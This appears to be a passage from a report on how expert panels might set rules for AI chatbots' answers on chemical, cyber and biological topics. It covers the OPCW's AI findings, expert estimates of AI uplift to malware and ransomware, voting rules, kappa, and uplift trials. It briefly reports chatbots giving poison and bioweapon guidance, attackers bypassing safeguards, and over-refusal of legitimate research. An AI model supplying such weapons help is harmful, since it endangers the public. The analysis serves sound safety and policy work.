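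Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, because waterworks and factories need large amounts of it, but it is a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people.

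A panel could use the schedules to fill in the topic field of its items, and the criterion to decide about unlisted substances. It shouldn't treat the schedules as a list of subjects to refuse. A doctor may need to know how to treat a patient poisoned by a Schedule 1 chemical, so the panel has to distinguish questions about treatment, detection and destruction from questions about production.

The criterion is harder to apply to a chatbot's users than to a factory. Inspectors can visit a plant and compare its stocks with its products, but a chatbot usually has only the user's account of their purpose. Quantity is easier to use. Questions about a laboratory sample and a tankful may name the same substance and stage of work yet deserve different rulings. None of the six fields suggested earlier records quantity, so a chemistry panel should add it. This would help mainly with industrial chemicals,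 because even a very small amount of a nerve agent can kill.

### What a list of substances misses

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Convention and has a board of scientific advisers. In June 2025 the OPCW (2025) responded to the board, describing AI as one of the technologies fundamentally reshaping organic chemistry and calling for continuous examination. A temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries studied the subject throughout 2025. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026 with 16 recommendations.

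According to the report, thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Countries can add substances to the schedules but tend to do so late. They added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020, two years after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not yet listed.

AI can speed up the search for such compounds. The report describes a well-known study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known agents. These were only predictions, and an attacker would still have to make a compound, keep it stable and spread it. But a filter that checks for the names of listed substances would have missed the new molecules.

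A list also misses ordinary ingredients. Synthesis-planning software works backwards from a target molecule to chemicals that a laboratory can obtain. The advisers warn that it could find routes to a known agent using precursors that aren't on any of the schedules. A panel could restrict every possible precursor, but the AI system would then refuse questions about chemicals that factories handle every day.

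A rule based on the aim of the request would cover both new compounds and ordinary precursors. For example, the system could refuse to help choose or make any chemical for its ability to injure people. But chemists constantly ask about toxicity in order to avoid it. A paint manufacturer who asks which of ten ingredients is the most poisonous probably wants to remove it. The OPCW report cites software that predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test, covering 190,000 chemicals, with an average accuracy of 87%. The animal tests themselves were only 81% reproducible.

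Even a search for more dangerous compounds can be defensive. The advisers recommend that OPCW staff explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals around known agents and for finding routes that use uncontrolled precursors, to prepare the organisation for new threats. A system should refuse the same request from an anonymous user. The panel would need to allow an exception for a very small group of verified users, far fewer than all verified chemists.

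The report also covers companies that sell synthesis-planning software. It suggests that they test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and check users' identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose. The OPCW would keep a list of these vendors and pay special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification.

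The advisers also recommend a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Possible signs include unusual patterns of queries, anonymised access for sensitive questions, and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The advisers suggest drawing up the list in workshops with experts from member countries. A Delphi panel would suit this task, because experts could easily disagree about which contexts are legitimate, and a careless list would flag many students.

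Refusals and warning signs can fail, so the steps after an answer need safeguards too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends supplier screening and limits on AI systems that buy materials or carry out syntheses by themselves. But if a supplier checks orders only against the schedules, its screening has the same gap as a panel's list.

In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, and leave political considerations to the OPCW's Director-General and the member countries. A developer can learn from the report where a list of substances will fail, but the report doesn't rule on what a chatbot may answer. Someone still has to decide how many legitimate chemists a stricter rule may inconvenience.

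### Permission to test a computer system

In computer security, the aim of a request is even harder to infer from its technical content. BountyBench tests whether AI models can find, exploit or repair 40 real flaws for which software owners had offered rewards. A defender may need all three skills, since she may have to exploit a flaw to convince her employer that it matters. An attacker can use the first two unchanged.

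A hired tester and a criminal may run the same program against the same server, but the tester has the owner's permission. American and British computer crime laws depend heavily on whether access was authorised. Chemistry has no real equivalent to the owner's permission, because nobody can give permission for everyone a poison might reach.

Permission is also easier to check than intention. A system can ask the user to put a short code on the website she wants to test, which normally only someone who controls the site can do. An intruder who had already taken over the site would also pass. The check works best when the AI system runs the test itself and can refuse to test any other target, because a user who has been given an attack program as text can use it against any target.

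OpenAI's 2026 arrangements, described earlier, withhold exploits from the public and give approved defenders more help. Restricting help by task is simple to explain, but it denies honest testers one of their normal tools. Approving users gives that tool back to some testers, but it doesn't establish that a server's owner has agreed to a test. A panel should therefore make permission a separate field of the item, and say whether it covers one named system or any system the user chooses.

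### Answers whose hazard expires

Until a software flaw has a patch, a working exploit can threaten every system with the flaw. Releasing the patch can increase the danger at first, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. The number of targets then falls as owners install the patch. If 100,000 servers have the flaw and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, about 3,100 are still vulnerable after five weeks and about 100 after ten.

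Hospitals and factories may leave a security flaw unpatched for years because they can't easily switch their machines off. A panel's ruling on a flaw should therefore expire when a stated share of systems has the patch, with exceptions for equipment whose failure could kill people. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but it would work only if owners installed patches on time.

The speed of these changes also affects what a panel can usefully judge. By the time a Delphi study ends, most owners may have repaired the flaw. The panel has to rule in advance on a class of flaws and state how the ruling changes. The following rulings, for a program that exploits a known flaw in ordinary office software, are invented:

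| State of the flaw | Anonymous user | User with proven permission to test the system |
|---|---|---|
| No patch exists | Nothing | Everything |
| Patch is new and few owners have installed it | General terms | Everything |
| Almost every owner has installed it | Everything | Everything |

Instructions for protecting a system should be available to everyone at every stage. An AI system needs current information about patches to apply the table, because its training data may end before the flaw became public. Tests need the same information, because the right response to a prompt may change from refusing in March to answering in May, and a benchmark that kept the old label would count the answer as an error.

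Only answers about particular flaws go out of date in this way. General skills, such as hiding malicious software from security programs, remain useful after any one flaw is patched. In chemistry, a route to a poison will usually work as well in thirty years as it does today.

### Estimating the chance of successful malware

The two expert studies tried to measure how much a model's general skills help an attacker. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), described a criminal group that has used fraudulent emails to get into a large American company's systems. The experts estimated the group's chance of succeeding at the next step, developing and installing malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% if the group had no help from a language model.

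The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve that task but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make a private estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

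The experts' estimates rose from the 25% baseline to 30–35% for models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the second range is probably more relevant now.

The published estimates for the third task come from only five people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts for misreading the task. The experts had split into two discussion groups. Members of one group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of the other thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the third task, the first group's final estimates were 32%, 40%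 and 45%, while both remaining members of the second group gave 30%. Because the members of each group had talked before revising their estimates, the results are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

The procedure may also have pushed the estimates up. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Discussion could also change estimates a lot. One expert went from 75% to 30% on the first task, ending close to the 25% baseline and to everyone else's estimates. The change may reflect a corrected misunderstanding or anchoring. Participants also asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve each puzzle once or consistently, which a fuller description of the scenario would have settled beforehand.

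### Estimating the damage from ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method from one step to whole attacks. (Lorenz and Fritz, who later repeated both studies with language models as the experts, cite this one as Barrett et al.) The calculation for each kind of attack has four parts:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

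The team divided each attack into steps and assumed that the attackers must succeed at all of them. The experts estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before, and the attack's overall chance of success is the product of these estimates.

Modest increases in each factor can multiply into a large increase in the total in such a formula. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $20 million a year. Suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 25%, the success rate by 40% and the damage per success by 10%. The total more than doubles to $46.2 million, although no factor rises by more than 40%.

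The team built nine scenarios but had human experts estimate the effect of AI in only one, in which a capable criminal group uses ransomware against a small business. Ransomware locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part. Each had to estimate ten quantities for five levels of AI ability, and give a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a reason for each of the 50 best guesses. They did this twice, with an online discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate the experts, and one human specialist checked the results.

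The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those numbers grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Some answers also suggest that the exercise was too demanding. One expert gave a figure one third of the stated baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

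Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the ransomware study's exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts can see precisely where they disagree. This is sensible, because a critic can replace one doubtful estimate, such as the number of criminal groups, and recalculate the total without repeating the whole study.

### From a probability to a ruling

Both studies assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have downloaded a model that has none. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of the whole model. A panel deciding whether to allow one kind of answer needs to know the effect of that answer alone. This may be much smaller, because an attacker who is refused that answer can still use the model for everything else.

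Suppose a panel had that number, and agreed that a certain kind of help raises the chance of successful malware from 25% to 35%. If criminals reach this step 1,000 times a year, they succeed 100 more times. If a fifth of those extra successes lead to completed attacks that cost $1 million each, the help causes $20 million of extra damage a year. Suppose it also lets defenders prevent $30 million of damage. These are all factual estimates, although some would be very hard to make.

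The numbers still don't determine the ruling. Someone who compares only the totals would allow the help, because it prevents more damage than it causes. Someone else might object that the losses fall on small businesses without security staff, while most of the savings go to large companies that can afford testers, and so might restrict the help to verified testers, even if this prevented less damage overall. The two people agree on every number but disagree about whether some people should bear a risk for the benefit of others.

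Regulators also have to make a value judgement about how to act on uncertain estimates. The experts' range for a very capable model implies that criminals would succeed at this step 40% to 65% of the time, or 150 to 400 more times a year than without it. A regulator who plans for the higher figure will protect more victims if it is right, but obstruct defenders for little benefit if it is wrong. More accurate estimates would narrow the range, but the regulator would still have to decide whether protecting too few victims is worse than obstructing defenders for little benefit.

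The choice of unit can also hide a value judgement. The ransomware team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledged that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. A chemistry panel could hardly do the same, because the main harm from a chemical weapon is death and injury. It would have to ask openly how much delay to ordinary chemical research is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of an attack.

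## Why experts disagree and how disagreement is handled

Suppose a panel splits over whether an AI system should help an anonymous user with a failing virus culture, with five votes to refuse and four to answer. The count doesn't show what the members disagree about. Their written reasons are the best guide, and each cause of disagreement needs a different response:

| Cause | What the reasons show | What could help |
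|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the item | Members describe different users or different answers | A clearer item |
| Different estimates of fact | Members give different numbers for the same quantity | Better evidence, or a trial |
| Different weights on harm and benefit | Members accept the same numbers but rule differently | A decision by someone accountable to the public |
| Different professional experience | The vote follows job lines | Asking each group what it has seen that the other hasn't |

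Professional experience leads to disagreement mostly through the other three causes. A scientist who rates an item as safe may know how often the experiment fails even with help, or she may be tired of restrictions on her own work. Organisers can't tell which from her job title, but when a vote splits neatly by profession, they have good reason to ask panel members why they voted as they did.

### How one estimate flips a ruling

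A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on a single number. An answer is worth $5 to a legitimate user, a successful attack causes $10 billion in damage, and the answer raises a capable attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points.

expected harm per answer = share of requesters who are capable attackers × added chance of success × cost of an attack

If one requester in 10 million is such an attacker, the expected harm is $1 and the system should answer, but if one in 100,000 is, the expected harm is $100 and it should refuse. The ruling changes at one in 2 million. Two panellists who share values and agree about all the virology could still vote in opposite ways because they estimate the proportion of attackers differently, and neither can check their estimate.

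Doubt about that share favours refusal. A panellist might be 95% sure that the share is one in 10 million and give the higher share a 5% chance. Her average expected harm is then $5.95, which is more than the answer is worth, so she should vote to refuse even though she thinks the answer is very probably worth giving. A colleague with the same beliefs who voted only on the most likely share would allow it. Organisers should therefore tell members whether to rate the most likely case or the average over all the cases they consider possible.

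The calculation also leaves a lot out. It expresses deaths in dollars and does not account for who bears the losses. It counts only the benefit to the user, although a working vaccine helps many other people. An attacker may need ten answers instead of one, and a researcher may give up on the system after a few refusals. The share of attackers may depend on the rule, since a permissive system could attract them. The calculation also allows only answering or refusing, although providing an outline or checking the user's identity might preserve most of the $5 and remove most of the harm.

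*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar calculation for AI capabilities as a whole. In one scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of roughly $8 million per death, and critics can dispute each figure separately. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the report and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty.

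Disagreement over one probability can also change budgets. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university research laboratory, quotes a paper on Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. On average, they put the chance of a biological attack on the United States within ten years at 32.6%. For a nuclear attack, 62% of them chose a figure between 10% and 50%. According to the paper, the top of that range would justify five times as much spending on defence as the bottom.

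### Estimates of the bioweapons threat

In the invented case, the two estimates of the share of attackers differed by a factor of 100, and real experts have differed by as much. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, is a Delphi study of the danger from bioweapons. *Risk* (2015), a blog post that reprints an Ars Technica article, gives the study's main results. The 59 participants included past and present American officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs. They answered anonymously, read one another's answers and could then change their own.

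One question asked how likely it was that a large biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The answers ran from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%. The spread remained after panel members saw each other's answers, but the mean doesn't show it. If half a panel said 15% and the other half said 100%, the mean would be the same as if everyone had said 57.5%, but only the panel that agreed could give a government a usable estimate.

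Some of the spread in estimates may come from how broad the question is, because contaminated restaurant food and an engineered pandemic could both affect 100 people. Background also explains some of it, as participants trained in biology gave lower estimates and baby boomers tended to give higher ones than younger participants. The outcome at the end of the decade wouldn't do much to show who was right, since someone who estimates a 57.5% chance of an attack also sees a 42.5% chance of none.

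Other surveys of life scientists fit the lower estimates. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Bioterror Threat Perceived as Real but Low, Says Survey of Scientists* (2015) describes one in which researchers saw a real but not overwhelming risk of an attack within five years. Most doubted that dual-use knowledge, tools or techniques would contribute to one. Biologists may be right, because they know how hard the work is. But they may also underestimate the risk, because they have the most to lose from restrictions on research and rarely see intelligence about people planning attacks.

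Intelligence analysts and science advisers don't seem to exchange much evidence. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* describes contacts between the two groups in the United States as limited and ad hoc. It also criticises many assessments for concentrating on narrow technical details and neglecting the social and scientific conditions that affect what terrorists can do. If that is right, putting both groups on one panel could correct some estimates, provided the members explain their numbers to each other.

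Discussion doesn't always resolve disagreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks in which participants debated their predictions. Afterwards, the biosecurity experts' median estimate of the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of people was still over twice the superforecasters'.

Asking experts for more than one estimate can at least show where they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities or if certain safeguards were in place. Suppose one expert says that AI would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another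 says from 2% to 4%. Their estimates of the risk differ twentyfold, but both think AI would double it. Someone deciding what a chatbot may answer needs to know both facts, and a single question about the risk with AI would reveal only the twentyfold difference.

Experts' priorities differ too. The panel in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, another Delphi study, tended to worry most about naturally occurring pathogens, then accidental release, and finally deliberate release. A panellist who ranks the risks this way has good reason to see refusals as harmful, because they hinder people who study natural outbreaks.

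### What anonymous experts told 80,000 Hours

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts about AI and let them speak anonymously. Its *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* concludes that they generally saw new risks but disagreed about how large and immediate those risks were. The experts gave very different reasons for their views in the interviews, which appear in *Anonymous answers*.

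Expert 5 called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat, arguing that dangerous laboratory work is far too hard to learn from a language model. Expert 4 thought most attackers don't know how to choose the right questions or plan a weapon as a whole system, and worried that AI could soon do this for them, a risk that a laboratory scientist might overlook. Expert 9 had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist, and found the current talk a little too alarmist. Expert 10 thought that work once expected to take decades, such as designing new pathogens, might now take months or years.

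These disagreements are mostly about facts, and later trials provide evidence on some of them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Expert 5 would have predicted this, but the result is also compatible with a sizeable gain. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI became much more accurate at biology tasks on a computer, which are closer to the planning that worried Expert 4. The interviews were about a year old when 80,000 Hours published them, so some experts may have changed their minds.

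The same interviews show how a short question can hide disagreement. Experts 5 and 12 both said that AI language models or recent advances had not much changed their priorities. But Expert 5 thought that chatbots posed no threat, while Expert 12 thought that the existing work on controlling biological materials had become more urgent. A survey that asked only whether priorities had changed would have recorded the same answer for both.

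Several experts also wanted to stop attackers at a later point. Experts 1 and 5 stressed checks on orders of synthetic DNA, though Expert 5's main worry was AI design tools, which could produce dangerous sequences that today's checks miss. A panellist who trusts such checks might let a chatbot answer a question that a colleague would refuse, even if they agree about how useful the answer is. An item should therefore state which other safeguards the panel may assume.

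### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who choose between "answer" and "refuse" will agree on many items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of refusal but spread the refusals over the items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. In the following invented example, two raters judge two sets of 100 items:

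| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "refuse" | 45 | 2 |
| Both say "answer" | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says "refuse" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "refuse" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the lopsided set each rater refuses 7 items and answers 93, so the expected agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 0.13, and ten disagreements reduce that margin to 0.03, which makes kappa low. The raters agreed on 90% of all items, but on only two of the 12 that at least one of them wanted to refuse. If the dangerous items are the reason for having a panel, the low kappa is more informative than the 90% agreement.

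Published studies show that kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split, as well as on how often annotators agree. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) had two people label 200 model responses as refusals or compliance. They agreed on 90.5%, and the classes were almost equal in size, so kappa was 0.81. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 77 refusals was explicit and agreed on 97.4%. Kappa was still only 0.82, because the labels were so uneven that about 86% agreement was expected by chance. The annotators also looked for hedging and found none. Expected agreement was therefore 100%, which made kappa undefined because its formula divides by zero, even though the annotators had never disagreed. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore publish the counts with it.

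Researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, for three or more raters. Three people labelled model responses for *SciIntBench* (2026). They all agreed on 88.3% of the responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878.

All these figures measure agreement about what a model did. Two raters can agree that a system refused to help with a virus culture and still disagree about whether it should have. Figures for agreement on that judgement are much harder to find. In the closest comparison from medicine, the separate expert panels on hysterectomy did not agree adequately about when the operation was appropriate.

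A response labelled as compliance isn't necessarily harmful. Quan and colleagues asked 32 models to design protein toxins and ran software checks on whether the results resembled plausible, toxic proteins. Ten models refused nothing, yet the share of their responses that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%, so some of them were bad at the task. The checks are predictions, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. Even so, a kappa of 0.81 for spotting refusals is very weak evidence of whether the answers were dangerous, and it can't show which answers a panel should allow.

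### Choosing a rule for a split panel

Organisers should first try rewriting the item or splitting it by type of user, which settled the dispute over the virus culture in the worked example. But splitting helps only if the system can tell the users apart. Every panellist would help an honest student and refuse a murderer, but a chatbot can't apply that rule if both send the same message.

If the split survives, the organisers need a decision rule. Suppose nine members rate an answer 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, where 1 to 3 means refuse and 7 to 9 means answer:

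| Rule | Ruling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take the median | Answer | Three firm objections have no effect |
| Require 75% to permit | Refuse | Three cautious members can block the other six |
| Let any one member veto | Refuse | One mistaken member can block everyone |
| Publish the split | None | The developer still needs a default |

One extreme member can't easily distort the median, but the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects. Here the result would be the same if all three low ratings had been 1. The RAND/UCLA disagreement test is meant to detect such splits, but these ratings would not count as disagreement under its newer formula.

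A supermajority makes sense when mistakes in one direction cost more. Suppose that wrongly answering is three times as bad as wrongly refusing. Answering is then the better choice only if the chance that it is right exceeds three in four:

required chance = cost ratio / (cost ratio + 1)

At a ratio of 9, the required chance is 90%. These numbers are unsuitable as voting thresholds because a vote share isn't a probability. Nine members who all rely on the same mistaken paper will vote unanimously for the wrong ruling. The formula is more useful for making organisers say how much worse they think one mistake is than the other. That is a value judgement, and organisers leave it unstated when they choose a threshold of 75% out of habit.

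Giving every member a veto helps when only one of them knows which step usually stops an attacker, but larger panels will block many more harmless items by mistake. If each member independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless item, a single veto would block 37% of harmless items on a panel of nine and 72% on a panel of 25. Requiring two objections reduces the figure for nine members to 7%, but a lone expert who is right would then have to persuade a colleague. For items that could lead to mass death, organisers could let one member suspend a ruling by naming a specific danger, then require a second member's support to block the item after the panel has discussed that danger.

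A tie-break rule favours one side of a disagreement. Weidener and colleagues used three AI judges to grade replies in RefusalBench and recorded the most restrictive grade when all three chose different grades. This can make a model look stricter than the middle grade would, but it doesn't change what users receive. A panel that used the same tie-break for its rulings would withhold answers from users.

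When experts disagree about values, the most honest response is to publish the vote count. A regulator could use the count, as with a policy Delphi, but a company could quote whichever side suited its business, and its system would still have to respond to users. The organisers should therefore also decide, before the vote, what the system will do by default if the panel is divided. Advisory bodies can act on a divided vote too, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has done.

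None of these rules can make up for misunderstanding why the members disagree. If the nine members disagree about how many novices the answer would help, a trial may be more useful than any voting rule. A trial won't help resolve a disagreement about how much risk strangers should bear, and a veto merely gives that decision to the most cautious member.

### How consensus filtering removes the hardest items

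Test designers often deal with disagreement by leaving out disputed items, which can remove most of the hard ones. This is an inference from arithmetic, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose five reviewers judge 200 prompts. Each reviewer independently reaches the usual ruling 98% of the time on 150 easy prompts and 70% of the time on 50 hard ones. If the designers keep only the prompts with unanimous rulings, about 136 easy prompts and nine hard ones remain, so the hard share of the test falls from 25% to about 6%.

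Removing the prompts on which reviewers disagreed raises scores. A system that matches the usual ruling on 95% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones would score 86% on the full set and 93% on the filtered one. The reviewers would also appear to agree perfectly. Neither the filtered score nor the agreement rate measures how the system handles the prompts that divide experts, which are the ones for which it most needs a rule.

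BioTIER required consensus approval for every prompt, which may have made the test easier if reviewers dropped ambiguous prompts. Clarifying those prompts instead would have kept the hard cases and made them fairer. The effect of requiring consensus also depends on what reviewers must agree about. Quan and colleagues kept a protein in their dataset only if three AI judges all rated its description complete enough to use. That filter could remove poorly documented proteins, but it didn't require agreement on whether a model should answer.

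Designers have good reasons to filter out disputed prompts. A wrong label lowers a system's score for a correct decision, and when experts split evenly on a prompt, no label would satisfy everyone. Designers could still keep these prompts in a separate set, with the vote on each one, and leave them out of the main score. A developer could then compare its system with the range of expert opinion. If the system answered every prompt that four of five experts would refuse, the developer would have to explain why. If it refused every prompt that four of five would answer, researchers' complaints about refusals would have some basis.

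## Public availability as the baseline

A panellist who votes to answer the question about the failing virus culture may add that the same advice is already in published laboratory guides. AI companies defend their chatbots in a similar way. The argument has three steps:

1. An answer matters only through the difference it makes to what people can do.
2. Public information makes no difference, because anyone who wants it can get it without the system.
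3. A system may therefore repeat anything that is public.

Researchers call the difference in the first step uplift, and they measure it by subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the AI system − chance of success with the baseline alone

The baseline is the tools and information that a panel assumes a person has without the AI system. If 8% of beginners would succeed at a task with a library and a search engine, and 10% would succeed with a chatbot as well, the chatbot's uplift is 2 percentage points. If the baseline already includes an equally good rival chatbot, the uplift is zero. The choice of baseline can therefore determine the panel's decision before anyone has judged the answer.

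The first step is mostly sound, but uplift doesn't cover everything that matters. It describes the effect of an answer on someone who is already trying, but an easy answer may tempt more people to try. That would lead to more attacks even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A developer may also want to refuse a user who has announced a plan to kill someone, even if the answer wouldn't help. Most of the disagreement, though, is about the second step.

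### Public information that is hard to use

Anyone may read a published paper, but a beginner may not be able to find it, follow it or tell whether it is right. What a chatbot adds depends on the state of the public information:

| State of the public information | What a chatbot can add |
|---|---|
| Explained in standard textbooks | Little except speed |
| In one specialist paper among thousands | The right search terms, or the content itself |
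| Scattered over many sources | Selection and order |
| Contradictory or partly wrong | A choice between versions, which may also be wrong |
| Correct but too brief for a beginner | Explanation, and help when the work fails |

The second step of the argument is close to true only in the first row. OpenAI seems to accept this. In its 2025 post on biology, it wrote of helping science while "maintaining the barrier to harmful information", and a barrier can consist of time and effort even when every source is public.

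Even specialists can find public information hard to use. In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based tasks, experts scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about failed experiments, and novices with only the internet scored 5%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI systems and help from their colleagues. Some of the answers may not be public, but either way it is misleading to say that anyone can look up the answers to questions like these.

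Another part of the study suggests that finding the right source is much of the difficulty. On one of the eight sets of tasks, the researchers gave participants the published paper describing the key method. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with AI 53%, whereas AI users did better on the other seven sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the advantage of using AI, because nobody had to search for it. The evidence is weak, since the AI models were not given the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

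A chatbot can also lead people away from good public information. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group asked for materials for a DNA-assembly task sooner than the internet-only group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Beginners have the same difficulty choosing between web pages, but a chatbot, unlike a web page, can also encourage their mistakes. Anthropic's evaluators found that the company's models often built enthusiastically on an expert's unworkable idea.

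People who favour answering have a good argument when the material is in textbooks. Suppose a million students a year ask how viruses enter cells, and an attacker could learn the same thing in a library in an afternoon. Refusing to answer would delay the attacker by one afternoon but could take up a million afternoons of the students' time. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, judges that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

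The reply gets weaker further down the table, because fewer students need help with specialist work that keeps failing, and that help may save an attacker months instead of an afternoon. A panellist who gives "it's public" as a reason should therefore say which row applies.

### The dispute of April 2026

According to SFist, the chatbot answers that the New York Times reported on in April 2026 covered how to acquire genetic material, modify pathogens and release them in public places, and sometimes how to avoid detection. The companies replied that the outputs were public and didn't enable real harm, which are two separate defences. The first would excuse a complete set of instructions if every part had already been published, while the second would excuse even secret information if it wasn't enough to act on. A company that relies on the second defence needs to know which missing step would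 stop an attacker, and has to check again with each new model, because the new model may supply that step.

David Relman said that a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. This complaint is hard to answer by pointing out that the information is already public. A search engine is most useful to people who already know what to look for, so a system that raises the next question itself adds something even if every fact in its answer is public. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. That combination might also be new even if every fact in it was public.

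Neither side measured uplift. Relman and Esvelt are specialists who can recognise a good answer and steer a conversation towards it, and their tests had no comparison group working without a chatbot. SFist's summary of the companies' reply includes no evidence that a beginner could have found the same material. The two sides also disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since the companies acknowledged continuing risks and experts said an attack would still take considerable expertise.

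According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Pearl notes that OpenAI apparently told the Journal most of the requests were about poisons. The report is better evidence than the experts' tests are that ordinary users ask such questions and get clear answers, but it doesn't establish how many of them could have found an equally clear guide elsewhere.

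The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. These possibilities overlap, because easier access counts as uplift if it raises an attacker's chance of success.

### Trials against the internet

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving one group an AI system and the internet, and another group the internet alone. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early OpenAI study that used this baseline with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. The two trials published in 2026 made the same comparison with novices and got very different results.

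The measured uplift in the laboratory trial was −1.4 points (5.2% against 6.6%). In the computer-based study, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 12 points. (The figure of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report is a ratio of odds, which is why it is larger than 17 divided by 5.)

The definition of success is part of the explanation. A test question needs one correct answer, but the laboratory sequence required participants to complete three tasks within eight weeks. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each task from 40% to 45%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 9.1%. In groups of about 76 people, that means about seven successes instead of five, a gain that a trial of that size would probably miss. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of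 the odds of success.

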